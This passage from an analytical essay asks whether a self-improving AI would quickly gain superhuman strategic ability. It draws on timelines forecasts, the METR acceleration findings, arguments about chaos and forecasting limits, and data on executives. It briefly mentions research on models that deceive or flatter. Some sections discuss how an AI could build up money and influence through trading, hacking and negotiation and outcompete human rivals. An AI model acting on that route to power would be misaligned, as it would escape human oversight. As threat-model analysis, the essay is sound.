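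| Superintelligence | AI far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive domains | Strategy above the level of the best groups, almost by definition |

The bootstrapping argument concerns the step from the second row to the third. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI must be able to run an election campaign, which a Superhuman AI Researcher need not be able to do. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, their revision of 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028. So in a large share of the futures they consider, an AI that can do all white-collar work, including a chief executive's, arrives only months after one that can replace a research department.

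The model reaches this result by treating capability as a single number. It converts the effective compute used in training into a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one scale:

ECI = a + b · log(effective compute)

Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. In August 2026 the forecasters put the current score at 161, rising by 15 points a year. Like the I in Bostrom's equation, the score does not distinguish skill at designing experiments from skill at splitting a hostile coalition. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that a single scalar of this kind "seems increasingly fraught". Lifland adds that the model assumes progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, and guesses that a more realistic treatment would make even the coding dates slightly later. That assumption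 matters a good deal more for strategy, because good data are much scarcer there than for code.

The forecast dates have moved a lot. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which would have put the transition from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029, and Lifland's was January 2030.

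The simplest of the August calculations shows how such dates arise. Let u be the "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The forecasters assume that the part of u above 1 doubles every d months:

u(t) = 1 + (u₀ − 1) · 2^(t/d)

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when AI can replace the programmers. The excess over 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The group had earlier relied on the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from a non-profit that tests AI models, shows how fragile that method was, since changing one poorly known parameter could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

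The November revision followed METR's finding that one company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Their methods now give dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. The trends they extend cover research taste, labour saved and the share of research tasks that AI performs, but not negotiation, coalition-building or competition. Their forecast that superhuman strategy will soon follow superhuman research therefore rests on the single capability number and their own judgement.

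### What the loop would be aimed at

Weinstein-Raun pointed out in *Not all capabilities will be created equal* that a self-improving system might not be trying to become superhuman at strategy. A laboratory that wants faster AI research will train its models to do that research, which is mostly code, mathematics and experiments. It will also favour tasks that a computer can mark. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes the largest recent gains as being in software engineering tasks of this kind, which are easy and cheap to verify. Several rounds of self-improvement could therefore produce models that are extremely good at programming but have never practised negotiating.

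In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that owners would have little reason to extend AI from research to strategy. They distinguish work that people can judge on its merits, such as a bridge design or software, from strategies that nobody can assess with confidence until they have run their course. They expect AI's value to lie overwhelmingly in work that people can judge. On their view, an AI could help improve AI without being especially qualified to run a company. They also doubt that a sensible board would blindly follow a machine's ten-year plan, since boards already disagree about how to evaluate human chief executives.

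The reply is that good strategic judgement is extremely valuable, and research labour would be cheap by then. A company that could do ten years of research in one would have a commercial motive to devote some of it to the skills firms now pay executives most for. It could sell strategic advice without first persuading any board to hand over control. States would want the same skills for military planning. An AI that runs a laboratory might also learn some strategy without being trained for it, because it has to divide scarce computing power among projects, delegate work and guess what competitors will release. But its staff would be copies of itself or other AIs trained to cooperate, so it would learn little about managing people who resent it.

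If this were the only objection, AI's strategic ability would lag behind its research ability for as long as its owners had other priorities. That could be a few weeks or a long time, and outsiders might not know when the priorities changed.

### Learning about people from records

An AI in a very fast research loop would have to learn about humans almost entirely off-policy, from records of other people's actions, which is the other half of Weinstein-Raun's point. These records contain the results of the moves people made, but not of the moves they rejected. Suppose an AI reads the history of a thousand pay disputes and finds that unions that threatened to strike won larger rises. The threats may have worked, or perhaps only strong unions made threats and they would have won anyway. More histories of the same kind would not settle the matter, but a negotiator would soon find out by sometimes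 making the threat and sometimes not. An AI that invents new tactics has a further problem, because its moves will create situations that the records don't contain.

Faster AI research would make this problem worse. If research ran 50 times as fast as it does now, a minister who took three weeks to answer a letter would delay the experiment by the equivalent of almost three years of research at today's pace. That research could produce several generations of models before the reply arrived.

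Weinstein-Raun doubts that this would keep AI below superhuman strategy, and there are decent reasons to agree. People also learn much of their strategy second-hand, from memoirs, case studies and colleagues' stories, and a model can read far more of these. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker takes in about two million tokens (short pieces of text) a year, and that a future AI would train on about a trillion. That is 500,000 years of the worker's reading, although they give the figure as five million. The written record also includes private reasoning as well as outcomes. In diaries, court evidence and leaked messages, people explain why they rejected a course of action, which partly makes up for the lack of evidence about moves nobody made.

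Deployed models also give developers a source of experience that a sealed laboratory would lack. They hold millions of conversations, and in each the model chooses its words and receives a real person's response. A developer could vary the model's approach at random between users, which would separate the effect of a tactic from the circumstances in which people normally use it. This should teach a model a great deal about how people react from one message to the next. It is less useful for learning to manage a hostile coalition, because most users want the model's help, most conversations end quickly, and the developer seldom finds out whether the advice worked. Agents that run businesses get feedback on the longer-term results of their decisions, but there are fewer of these agents and the results take longer to arrive.

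The off-policy objection is therefore strongest for skills that people use against one another over months, and weakest for prediction and conversation. If it holds, an AI leaving a fast research loop would be like a brilliant graduate with no experience of office politics. The AI would still need some lessons, though it might need far fewer than a human.

### Slow outcomes and the training signal

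Waiting for results is one problem, and learning from them when they come is another. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. Barak and Edelman argue that this method may break down when the reward comes only after many steps. If each step carries a probability p of leading to a dead end, the chance that a run of H steps reaches the reward is

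P = (1 − p)^H

With a 1% chance of a dead end at each step, a run of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, while a run of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. Every failed run scores zero, so the system gets the same feedback whether a plan failed at step 3 or step 900.

| Chance of a dead end at each step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
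| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

A program that plays chess against itself can easily make 23,000 attempts. It can also return to an earlier position and try a different move, as Barak and Edelman point out, and nobody can do that with a merger or a war. If each attempt is a five-year effort to win over an industry, even 23 are hard to arrange. Ten thousand agents could each pursue such a plan in parallel, but the first result would still take five years, and a research loop that lasted one year would be over by then.

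The table also suggests an answer, because cutting the error rate by a factor of ten lets a system run ten times as far with the same chance of success. An AI that is already competent therefore gets far more signal from each attempt than a beginner does, and models pre-trained on human text start out competent at many things. When GPT-3 was a leading example of AI, Barak and Edelman could fairly say that reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games, but that is no longer true. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with gains in coding and mathematics. Redwood Research reports that, by METR's measure, the length of the tasks that leading models could complete half the time doubled roughly every three and a half months in 2025. However,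 METR defines a task's length as the time it takes a person. A machine can write a program in an afternoon that would take someone a month, and can test it at once, but a five-year campaign still takes about five years if voters and rivals set the pace.

Intermediate rewards help more than any other measure. Suppose a trainer divides the 1,000 steps into ten stretches of 100, rewards the completion of each and lets the system restart from the last one it completed. At a 1% error rate, the system needs about 27 attempts in total to complete all ten stretches, compared with 23,000 attempts if it must complete all 1,000 steps in one run. Sales, opinion polls and signed agreements give real strategists similar signals. But good strategy sometimes means doing worse on such measures for a while, as when a company loses money to gain a market. An AI trained on quarterly results would learn to produce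 good quarterly results, not to accept such losses. To do better, a trainer needs a way to recognise a promising position before the contest ends, and judging positions is a large part of the strategic skill the trainer is trying to create.

Simulation restores the ability to restart, but it makes the agent's training depend on the simulator. A language model can play the regulator, the rival firm and the wavering ally, and an agent can meet them a million times in a night. The agent will learn to exploit whatever the simulator gets wrong about people. If the simulated ministers yield to flattery more readily than real ones do, the agent will learn to rely on flattery. Developers can correct such errors by checking the simulator against real behaviour. This again takes time, but correcting a simulator requires much less real experience than training an agent from scratch.

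A superhuman AI researcher might also find methods that need far fewer examples. Human strategists prove that such methods are possible. A general may fight in only two wars, and a prime minister seldom wins more than three elections, yet some of them become very good at strategy. Besides learning from the final result, they work out what went wrong at each stage and borrow from other fields, and they can carry on after most setbacks. The calculation is therefore a strong argument against training strategy by final rewards alone, but it gives little reason to doubt that an AI able to invent other ways to learn could learn it well. It is a separate dispute whether a cleverer strategist would have much to learn at such long range, since the world may be too chaotic to predict.

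### Limits from computing power

Self-improvement might also stall before it produced strategic skill. Barak and Edelman note that AI performance has followed "scaling laws", regular relations between a model's performance and the data and computing power that went into it. If those relations set a hard limit on what a given amount of hardware can do, a system cannot improve itself indefinitely by rewriting its software. Improvement would then depend mainly on acquiring more resources. This would reverse the bootstrapping argument, because an AI that needed chips, electricity and permits to grow would first have to be good at getting them, or depend on people who were.

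Computing power also limits research because experiments need it. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has similarly argued that faster coding can raise output only so far when other work is a strict bottleneck. If coding previously took half of the time, even instant coding would at most double output.

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), who studies the possibility of an intelligence explosion, breaks the loop into three links: how much extra research labour a more capable AI supplies, how much that labour adds to total research effort when computing power stays fixed, and how much capability that effort yields. The loop speeds up by itself only if the three links together are strong enough. Davidson thinks the recent acceleration shows that the first link is much stronger than he had believed, and that it rules out the view that shortages of computing power would hold back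 progress immediately. Shortages could still hold it back somewhat later, which he always considered more plausible, and he calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

Genewein and colleagues distinguish exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate is constant, from a strong self-improvement loop, in which the rate would rise as AI improved. In theory, capability in such a loop would become infinite at a finite date. They expect frictions to slow growth long before then, producing an S-curve, but nobody knows where capability would level off.

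A slower loop would not necessarily leave strategy further behind research. Each generation of models would have more calendar time, and so more letters from ministers, completed negotiations and business results to learn from. If limited computing power slows the loop, the objection that AI lacks human contact therefore becomes weaker. If nothing slows it, AI may become superhuman at research with little experience of people, and the two milestones are more likely to arrive separately, even if only months apart.

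### Signs of acceleration in 2026

The best evidence that a self-improvement loop has started comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

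The estimate is less firm than that interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. In the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

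Anthropic's own statements were more cautious. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates progress, which covers speed-ups the company expects as well as those it has observed. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company said in an August report that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not doubled its pace. METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of that report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the acceleration threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on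 what it had observed from current models.

The qualification "well-specified" matters for strategy because a loop that doubles the rate of progress on tasks with clear answers might do the same for negotiation, or might do nothing for it. Two weeks later, METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covered work with less clear answers. According to Newsroom America's summary, models designed new tests of AI systems in one task, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Measurable skills had continued to improve exponentially over the same period. This is roughly what one would expect if the loop were improving skills that computers can check faster than judgement, although two tasks are weak evidence for a general rule.

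Experiments with automated researchers show the same division. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents could measure every fault, so they could try a method, check the score and try again.

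*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested models on a task that gave them no score to work towards. Models read 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and chose the better of each pair. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the apparent decline between August and November may be noise. The gap between the models and the experts is less likely to be. This kind of judgement did not visibly improve during a year in which one laboratory's models made about two years' progress on well-specified tasks.

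Yet models' judgement about research may be improving where it can be checked. In the August forecast, Halstead cites preliminary results from another group, P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on verifiable tasks. The lack of a reliable way to grade their judgement may hold models back more than any inability to judge.

### Research judgement as a proxy for strategic judgement

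*TASTE* may offer indirect evidence about strategic ability, because choosing a research project resembles choosing a strategy. Both involve judging which ideas are promising and committing scarce resources before anyone knows the outcome. If training on checkable tasks does not improve a model's choice between two research proposals, that is a reason to doubt that it will improve the model's choice between two ways of entering a market.

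But a strategist's main difficulty is that other people respond, conceal their intentions and search for weaknesses. Research problems don't present this difficulty, and comparing proposals doesn't test the ability to handle it. Research skill also includes technical knowledge that a strategist doesn't need. An AI could therefore be an excellent judge of experiments and a poor judge of people, or the reverse. GPT-6 Astra came first in the generated betting games of Shadarevian and colleagues and made almost no mistakes in the games the researchers could solve, while its successor did worse than a coin toss on *TASTE*. The versions differ and the *TASTE* sample is small, but the results suggest that skill at short contests and judgement about research can differ widely.

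The experts' labels are also opinions. A model that disagreed with them might sometimes be right, but nobody will know until somebody carries out the projects. Training a model in strategic judgement has the same problem, because a developer who rewards it for agreeing with experienced executives or generals will get a model that imitates them. Imitation could bring the model up to their level, but it would need actual results to be trained beyond that.

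Research judgement is a better guide to whether the loop will keep going. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI needs superhuman research taste to get from automated coding to everything else. If AI systems keep choosing research projects badly, companies will still need human researchers to choose for them, and the loop will run at a pace those people can follow. If AI systems learn to choose well, what that means for strategy will depend on how they learned. A method that worked only because experiments give answers within days would be of limited use for a five-year campaign. But if they learned good judgement from sparse, late and ambiguous results, there would be much less reason to expect strategy to lag behind.

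## Does an unpredictable world limit what intelligence can gain from strategy?

An AI could learn excellent judgement and still gain little from it if the results of strategy depend mostly on events nobody can foresee. Barak and Edelman argue this, and they also have doubts about training AI on distant rewards. They accept that AI may come to process information far better than people do, but they expect this skill to bring diminishing returns as the horizon (the time or number of steps between a decision and its outcome) lengthens.

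Barak and Edelman use weather forecasting as an analogy. Large computer simulations predict the weather days to weeks ahead much better than simple rules do. Further ahead, the simulations lose their advantage, until the best forecast is roughly the seasonal average, which anyone can look up. Barak and Edelman expect the same in economies, companies and countries, where many unpredictable people affect one another. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's advice that forecasters concentrate on a "Goldilocks zone" of questions that are too hard for a rule of thumb but not so hard that no method works.

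If strategy mostly lies beyond this zone, AI could far outperform human engineers but barely outperform human chief executives. Plans that depend on a long tree of moves and countermoves, which the essay calls "three-dimensional chess", would fail because events would soon take a course the tree didn't include. Barak and Edelman claim that AI wouldn't have much of a competitive advantage in long-term planning, not that an AI with long-term plans is impossible to build. If they are right, strategic superiority might arrive well after AGI, or be too slight to matter.

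### How far better information extends a forecast

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Barak and Edelman use the word loosely and say that real societies may not meet the full formal definition, but their argument needs only this growth of small errors. Suppose a forecaster's picture of the present contains an error e₀, which doubles every τ days:

e(t) = e₀ · 2^(t/τ)

The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size E, which happens at time

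T = τ · log₂(E / e₀)

If errors double every τ days, a forecaster who measures the present k times more accurately can predict only τ · log₂(k) days further ahead. With a doubling time of two days, measuring 1,000 times more accurately adds about 20 days. Seeing a year further would require measuring about 10^55 times more accurately. Better reasoning is limited in much the same way, because a small mistake about how a rival thinks also grows over successive moves.

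How severe the limit is depends on the doubling time.

| Improvement in accuracy | Extra horizon if errors double every two days | Extra horizon if errors double every year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 7 days | 3 years |
| 1,000 times | 20 days | 10 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 40 days | 20 years |

Some things in politics and business change quickly and others slowly. *Long range subjective probability* (2016), which describes forecasting exercises with horizons of up to a century, calls it far-fetched to predict who will be president of the United States in 25 years. National borders, the spread of nuclear weapons and countries' rankings by wealth change slowly, so predicting them is less far-fetched. A strategist therefore has a much better chance of predicting which countries will be rich in 2050 than who will govern them.

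A simple guess of "no change" also does well on slow variables, so their predictability helps an intelligent forecaster less than it might seem to. Barak and Edelman say sophisticated forecasters will struggle to beat this baseline. Intelligence can add the most when something changes slowly enough to follow but too much for "no change" to be a good guess, such as the cost of a new technology over ten years. How much of strategy depends on questions like that is an empirical matter that the calculation can't settle.

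### Are humans already near the limit?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue, in a passage quoted in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, that AI can "blow past" people in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks, including chess. They think many other tasks have a high "irreducible error", which comes from chance in the events themselves, and that human performance is already close to that limit.

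Narayanan and Kapoor name forecasting and persuasion as two such areas. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. Both skills are central to strategy, so if these predictions are right, even a superintelligence would have only a small edge over the best human groups in much of what strategists do.

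*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, describes these predictions as already falsified or soon to be. The forecasting results up to mid-2026 are not enough to show this. They put the best AI systems roughly level with the best people, which we would expect whether AI has reached a ceiling or is on its way past the human level.

Prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, offer some evidence of where the ceiling might be. A 2010 study found that the markets' error was only about 3% lower than that of simple statistical models for sports results, and 6% lower for film takings. If thousands of motivated bettors can barely improve on a formula, perhaps most of the remaining error is due to chance. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study, thinks AI will level off at or slightly above the human level.

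In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives about 70–30 odds against this view. His main objection is that sports leagues deliberately keep games unpredictable, using salary caps and drafts to even out the teams, while geopolitics has no such rules. Forecasters often measure accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability someone gave and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. In sports, the markets beat a guess of 50% on everything by 0.04 points. Professional forecasters on the site Metaculus beat it by 0.13, so they had already removed about three times as much uncertainty as the sports figures would suggest was possible. Reeves and his colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They repeated their analysis using only games between strong and weak teams, and the markets' advantage was still small.

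Alexander also makes rough estimates of how good the best possible forecaster could be, on a scale where an average person scores 0, professional forecasters score 35 and a perfect forecaster scores about 100. For each estimate, he imagines a market that gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen, and asks what probability the best possible AI would give it.

| Assumption about the best possible AI | Score | Probability it gives the event |
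|---|---|---|
| It improves on the best humans as much as markets improved on simple models | 56 | 54% |
| It improves on the best forecasting team as much as that team improved on earlier professionals | 65 | 56% |
| It is as far above top humans as the best chess programs are | 85 | 62% |

Alexander says he guessed some of the inputs, and the analogies could all be wrong. But the estimates show that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. An AI that moved a market from 50% to 54% would still be wrong about a lot, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. It could also be well ahead of any human, and a lead of that size matters a lot in some contests.

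Alexander adds that some long-range questions may depend very little on chance. Whether AI will have taken most human jobs by 2050 might depend mainly on facts about AI and economics that a sufficiently good analyst could work out today. If so, the advantage of greater intelligence doesn't always shrink as forecasts reach further ahead.

Persuasion has a different kind of limit, because people can refuse. Barak and Edelman compare it to getting a dog to give up a bone or a child to give up a toy, where being much cleverer helps surprisingly little. A commenter on their essay replied that social manipulation has had enormous effects throughout history. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction covers only persuading people to act against their own interests, which a strategist seldom needs to do. Most coalitions form because someone works out what each member wants and finds a deal that provides it,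 which is more like planning than manipulation.

### What the test scores of leaders show

Barak and Edelman also offer evidence from human leaders. They argue that if processing information were the key to leading a company or a country, leaders should come from the top 0.1% on tests of that ability, about three standard deviations above the mean. They check this against scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations, which nearly all young men in Sweden once had to take.

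| Occupation (Swedish men) | Average cognitive score, 1–9 | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, thousand kronor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

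Chief executives and politicians score well above average in cognitive ability but below doctors, even though heads of large companies earn three times as much as doctors. Barak and Edelman conclude that cognitive ability helps less with long-range decisions than with medicine or law. They find it implausible that companies are failing to hire cleverer chief executives, given how much they pay the ones they have.

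A larger study of the same tests partly supports them. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer followed 1.3 million Swedish men, of whom about 26,000 ran companies between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, and fewer than one in five were in the top 5%. Founders, many of whom had built successful businesses, scored slightly lower than chief executives of companies with no controlling family.

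But the army also had psychologists interview the conscripts and rate qualities such as persistence, initiative, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. The median head of a large company was in the top 8% on this rating. He was in the top 5% when Adams and colleagues combined this rating with the cognitive test score and height, which also predicts who becomes a chief executive. The interview rating counted for 58% of the combined score and the cognitive test for 31%.

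A job that needs several qualities will produce moderate scores on each one, even if employers choose very carefully. Suppose that fitness to run a company depends equally on nine unrelated qualities, and that boards appoint people three standard deviations above the mean in overall fitness. Their average on any single quality will be

3 / √9 = 1 standard deviation above the mean

which is close to what the cognitive test shows. The Swedish scores are therefore compatible with boards choosing the ablest one person in a thousand. They do show that the kind of intelligence such tests measure is only one part of the ability. Whether an AI would also excel at the other parts is unclear. It wouldn't lose its nerve or get tired, and the psychologists gave marks for composure and persistence. It might find it harder to win the trust of employees.

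Self-selection also complicates the comparison. Samuli Knüpfer and his co-authors suggest, according to Science Norway, that many of the brightest people may not want the pressure and uncertainty of running a company. If so, the scores reflect who applies for the job as well as who would be good at it. But their data limit how much this can explain. A third of the men with a better combination of traits than the median head of a large company had gone into management, and there were more than 100 of them for every head of a large company. Something else separated those who reached the top, perhaps an untested skill, good connections or luck.

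It would be more useful to know whether chief executives with higher scores get better results. Adams and colleagues found that the traits explained little of the variation in executives' pay, and even less of the variation in their effects on their companies. This weak relationship is hard to interpret because companies compete for talent. If the most able managers go to the largest or most troubled firms, their results may look ordinary even though anyone else would have done worse. Adams and colleagues note that when every firm has the manager who suits it, talent and company performance need not be related.

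Pay and company size rose with the traits in a nearly straight line, which is evidence against diminishing returns. The benefit of extra ability was small, but it did not shrink towards the top of the human range. Whether the pattern continues beyond that range is unknown. Barak and Edelman doubt that AI will make a second leap like the one from apes to humans. They reason that a computing system past a certain threshold of complexity can carry out any computation and is then limited by total resources, which a society of humans with computers can also increase. The commenter who pointed to the power of social manipulation replied that two computers that can run the same programs may still differ enormously in speed and efficiency.

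Other researchers have tested more directly whether it matters who runs a company. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), cited by Adams and colleagues, studied executives who moved between firms. If two companies both borrow more, or both earn more, while the same person runs them, that person is a likely cause. Studies of this kind find that individual executives do affect company policies and performance. One difficulty with the method is that boards often replace a chief executive when they already want a change of direction, and Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) have published a critique of it. Even if the effects are real, they don't show that more intelligent leaders do better.

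The same commenter objected that business acumen, charisma and military genius plainly exist. Barak agreed that leaders have talent but thought it depended on the situation. His example was Steve Jobs, who made Apple the largest company in the world but failed with NeXT, the computer company he ran between his two periods at Apple. The commenter replied that a brilliant mathematician might also solve one problem and get nowhere with a second, and that a large enough gap in talent can still produce very lopsided results. Both have a point, but famous careers are poor evidence for either side, because historians tend to study winners, some of whom may have been lucky. If 1,000 equally able generals each fought five battles with even odds, about 31 of them would win all five.

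### Advantages that accumulate

The commenter who defended business and military talent also objected to the use of chaos theory, because its standard results apply to systems that stay within fixed bounds. Weather is such a system. It goes through the same range of storms and clear days however it starts, so its starting point eventually becomes useless for forecasting. Wealth and technology, which have grown for centuries, have no such bounds on the timescales that matter here, so an early gain can still matter much later.

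A simple equation shows the difference. Let x be the size of a lead, and suppose that each year it changes by

x(t+1) = a · x(t) + chance

If a is 0.5, half of the lead disappears every year, and about a thousandth of it is left after ten years. A surprise that rivals quickly copy gives this kind of temporary advantage. If a is 1, as with money in a safe, the lead remains, although luck adds to it or subtracts from it. If a is 1.05, as with capital that earns 5% more than a rival's, a lead of 1 grows to about 11.5 after 50 years. An agent with that kind of lead can do well over decades without predicting what happens in any particular year.

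Barak answered by dividing the world into a predictable trend and noise. A simple rule captures the trend about as well as a complicated one. For example, everyone knows that capital compounds, and investing it doesn't take exceptional intelligence. Nobody can predict the noise in the long run, and complicated strategies are more sensitive to it, so the part that simple rules capture ends up deciding the result.

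This reply is good on prediction but weaker on strategy, because a cleverer agent doesn't have to foresee the trend better than others. It can change the trend for itself by designing a better product or wasting less money, and that advantage accumulates. The commenter added that faster processes steer slower ones, so a planner can start from a distant goal, work out which slow changes the goal requires, and choose this month's actions to bring them about. A country that wants a strong chip industry in 20 years can begin training engineers now without knowing which chips they will design.

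Accumulation can also favour whoever is already ahead. Human companies and governments start with nearly all the capital, land and legal authority. An AI that starts with very little but grows faster could still need decades to catch up, which would give its rivals time to respond.

### Strategy without long forecasts

Good strategists often avoid relying on long forecasts, and one way to do so is to keep options open. Suppose a company can build a factory for £10 million that will turn out to be worth either £15 million or £3 million, with equal odds. On average the factory is worth £9 million, so building it loses £1 million. If the company can first spend £0.5 million on a trial that reveals which it will be, and then build only in the good case, it makes an average profit of

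½ × (15 − 10) − 0.5 = £2 million

If the two possible values were £17 million and £1 million, the factory's average value would be unchanged, but the expected profit with a trial would rise to £3 million. The company gains more from the option when the future is less certain. Intelligence helps the company find cheap trials, read their results and give up in time, none of which requires predicting what will happen in ten years.

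Fast reactions also reduce the need for prediction. Nobody can say which way a broom balanced on its handle will fall, but a child can keep it upright by watching it and moving a hand. If errors double every two days, an error in a plan that nobody revises for 20 days grows to about 1,000 times its original size. Correcting the plan every day limits the growth between corrections to 41%. An AI that can read every report as it arrives has an advantage at this, provided its actions take effect quickly enough. Fast reactions would help much less with a decision that nobody can reverse, such as starting a war.

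The third method is to make many small bets with a slight edge. A player who wins 52% of even-money bets is hard to tell from a lucky amateur after one evening, but over 1,000 bets of equal size, the same player finishes ahead about 89% of the time.

| Number of bets | Chance of finishing ahead, winning 52% | Chance of finishing ahead, winning 54% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 54% |
| 100 | 62% | 76% |
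| 1,000 | 89% | 99% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

This happens because the expected gain grows in proportion to the number of bets, while the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. If the player also reinvests, staking 4% of the current total each time, a typical run of 1,000 bets at 52% multiplies the money by 2.2, and a typical run of 10,000 multiplies it by almost 3,000. The 54% column corresponds roughly to Alexander's most cautious estimate of the best possible forecaster. An AI could therefore be close to the limit of what anyone can predict, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and still almost always beat human rivals over a long enough series of small contests.

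*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a forecasting company whose founder said its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. AI systems can search for mispriced bets across hundreds of markets a week, whereas a person might need hours for each one. But the founder did not expect to multiply the money by the same factor again. The AI had already taken most of the easy profits, and rivals with similar systems had started competing for the rest.

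Small edges also lose much of their value when bets tend to fail together. If the results of any two of the 1,000 bets have a correlation of only 0.01, someone with a 52% chance of winning each bet finishes ahead about 65% of the time, down from 89%. Copies of one AI system could easily share a mistaken belief about how voters respond to inflation, for example, and many of their decisions would then go wrong at once. There may also be too few decisions for the edge to show. A chief executive who makes five equally important decisions in a career, with a 52% chance of getting each right, comes out ahead only 54% of the time.

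The diminishing-returns argument is therefore strongest for contests decided by a few large commitments whose results come much later, such as choosing an alliance or betting a company on one technology. A far more intelligent agent might do only slightly better in these than an experienced human group, and it could take decades for anyone to notice the difference. The argument is weak for activities made up of many quick decisions, including trading, advertising, hacking and routine negotiation. An AI could build up money and influence through these activities and draw on both to survive mistakes in the larger decisions.

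Unpredictability also limits both sides in a contest. If neither the AI nor its human rivals can predict events more than a month ahead, the one that uses that month better still has the advantage. The argument gives good reason to doubt that AI will win through a plan too deep for people to understand, but much less reason to doubt that it will win by being slightly better at thousands of ordinary decisions. Humans with AI tools could make many of those decisions just as well, however.

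## Can AI already predict world events as well as the best humans?

By late 2026, the best AI systems predicted events a few weeks or months away about as well as the best human forecasters, though people still disagree about how fair the comparisons are and how much of strategy they cover. Making thousands of ordinary decisions slightly better depends partly on predicting slightly better. Prediction is also the easiest part of strategy to measure, because anyone can score a forecaster's stated probability once the outcome is known.

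### How to score a forecast

Written as a formula, the Brier score is

B = (1/N) · Σ (p(i) − o(i))²

Here p(i) is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, o(i) is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and N is the number of events. Lower scores are better. Suppose only the first of three events happens.

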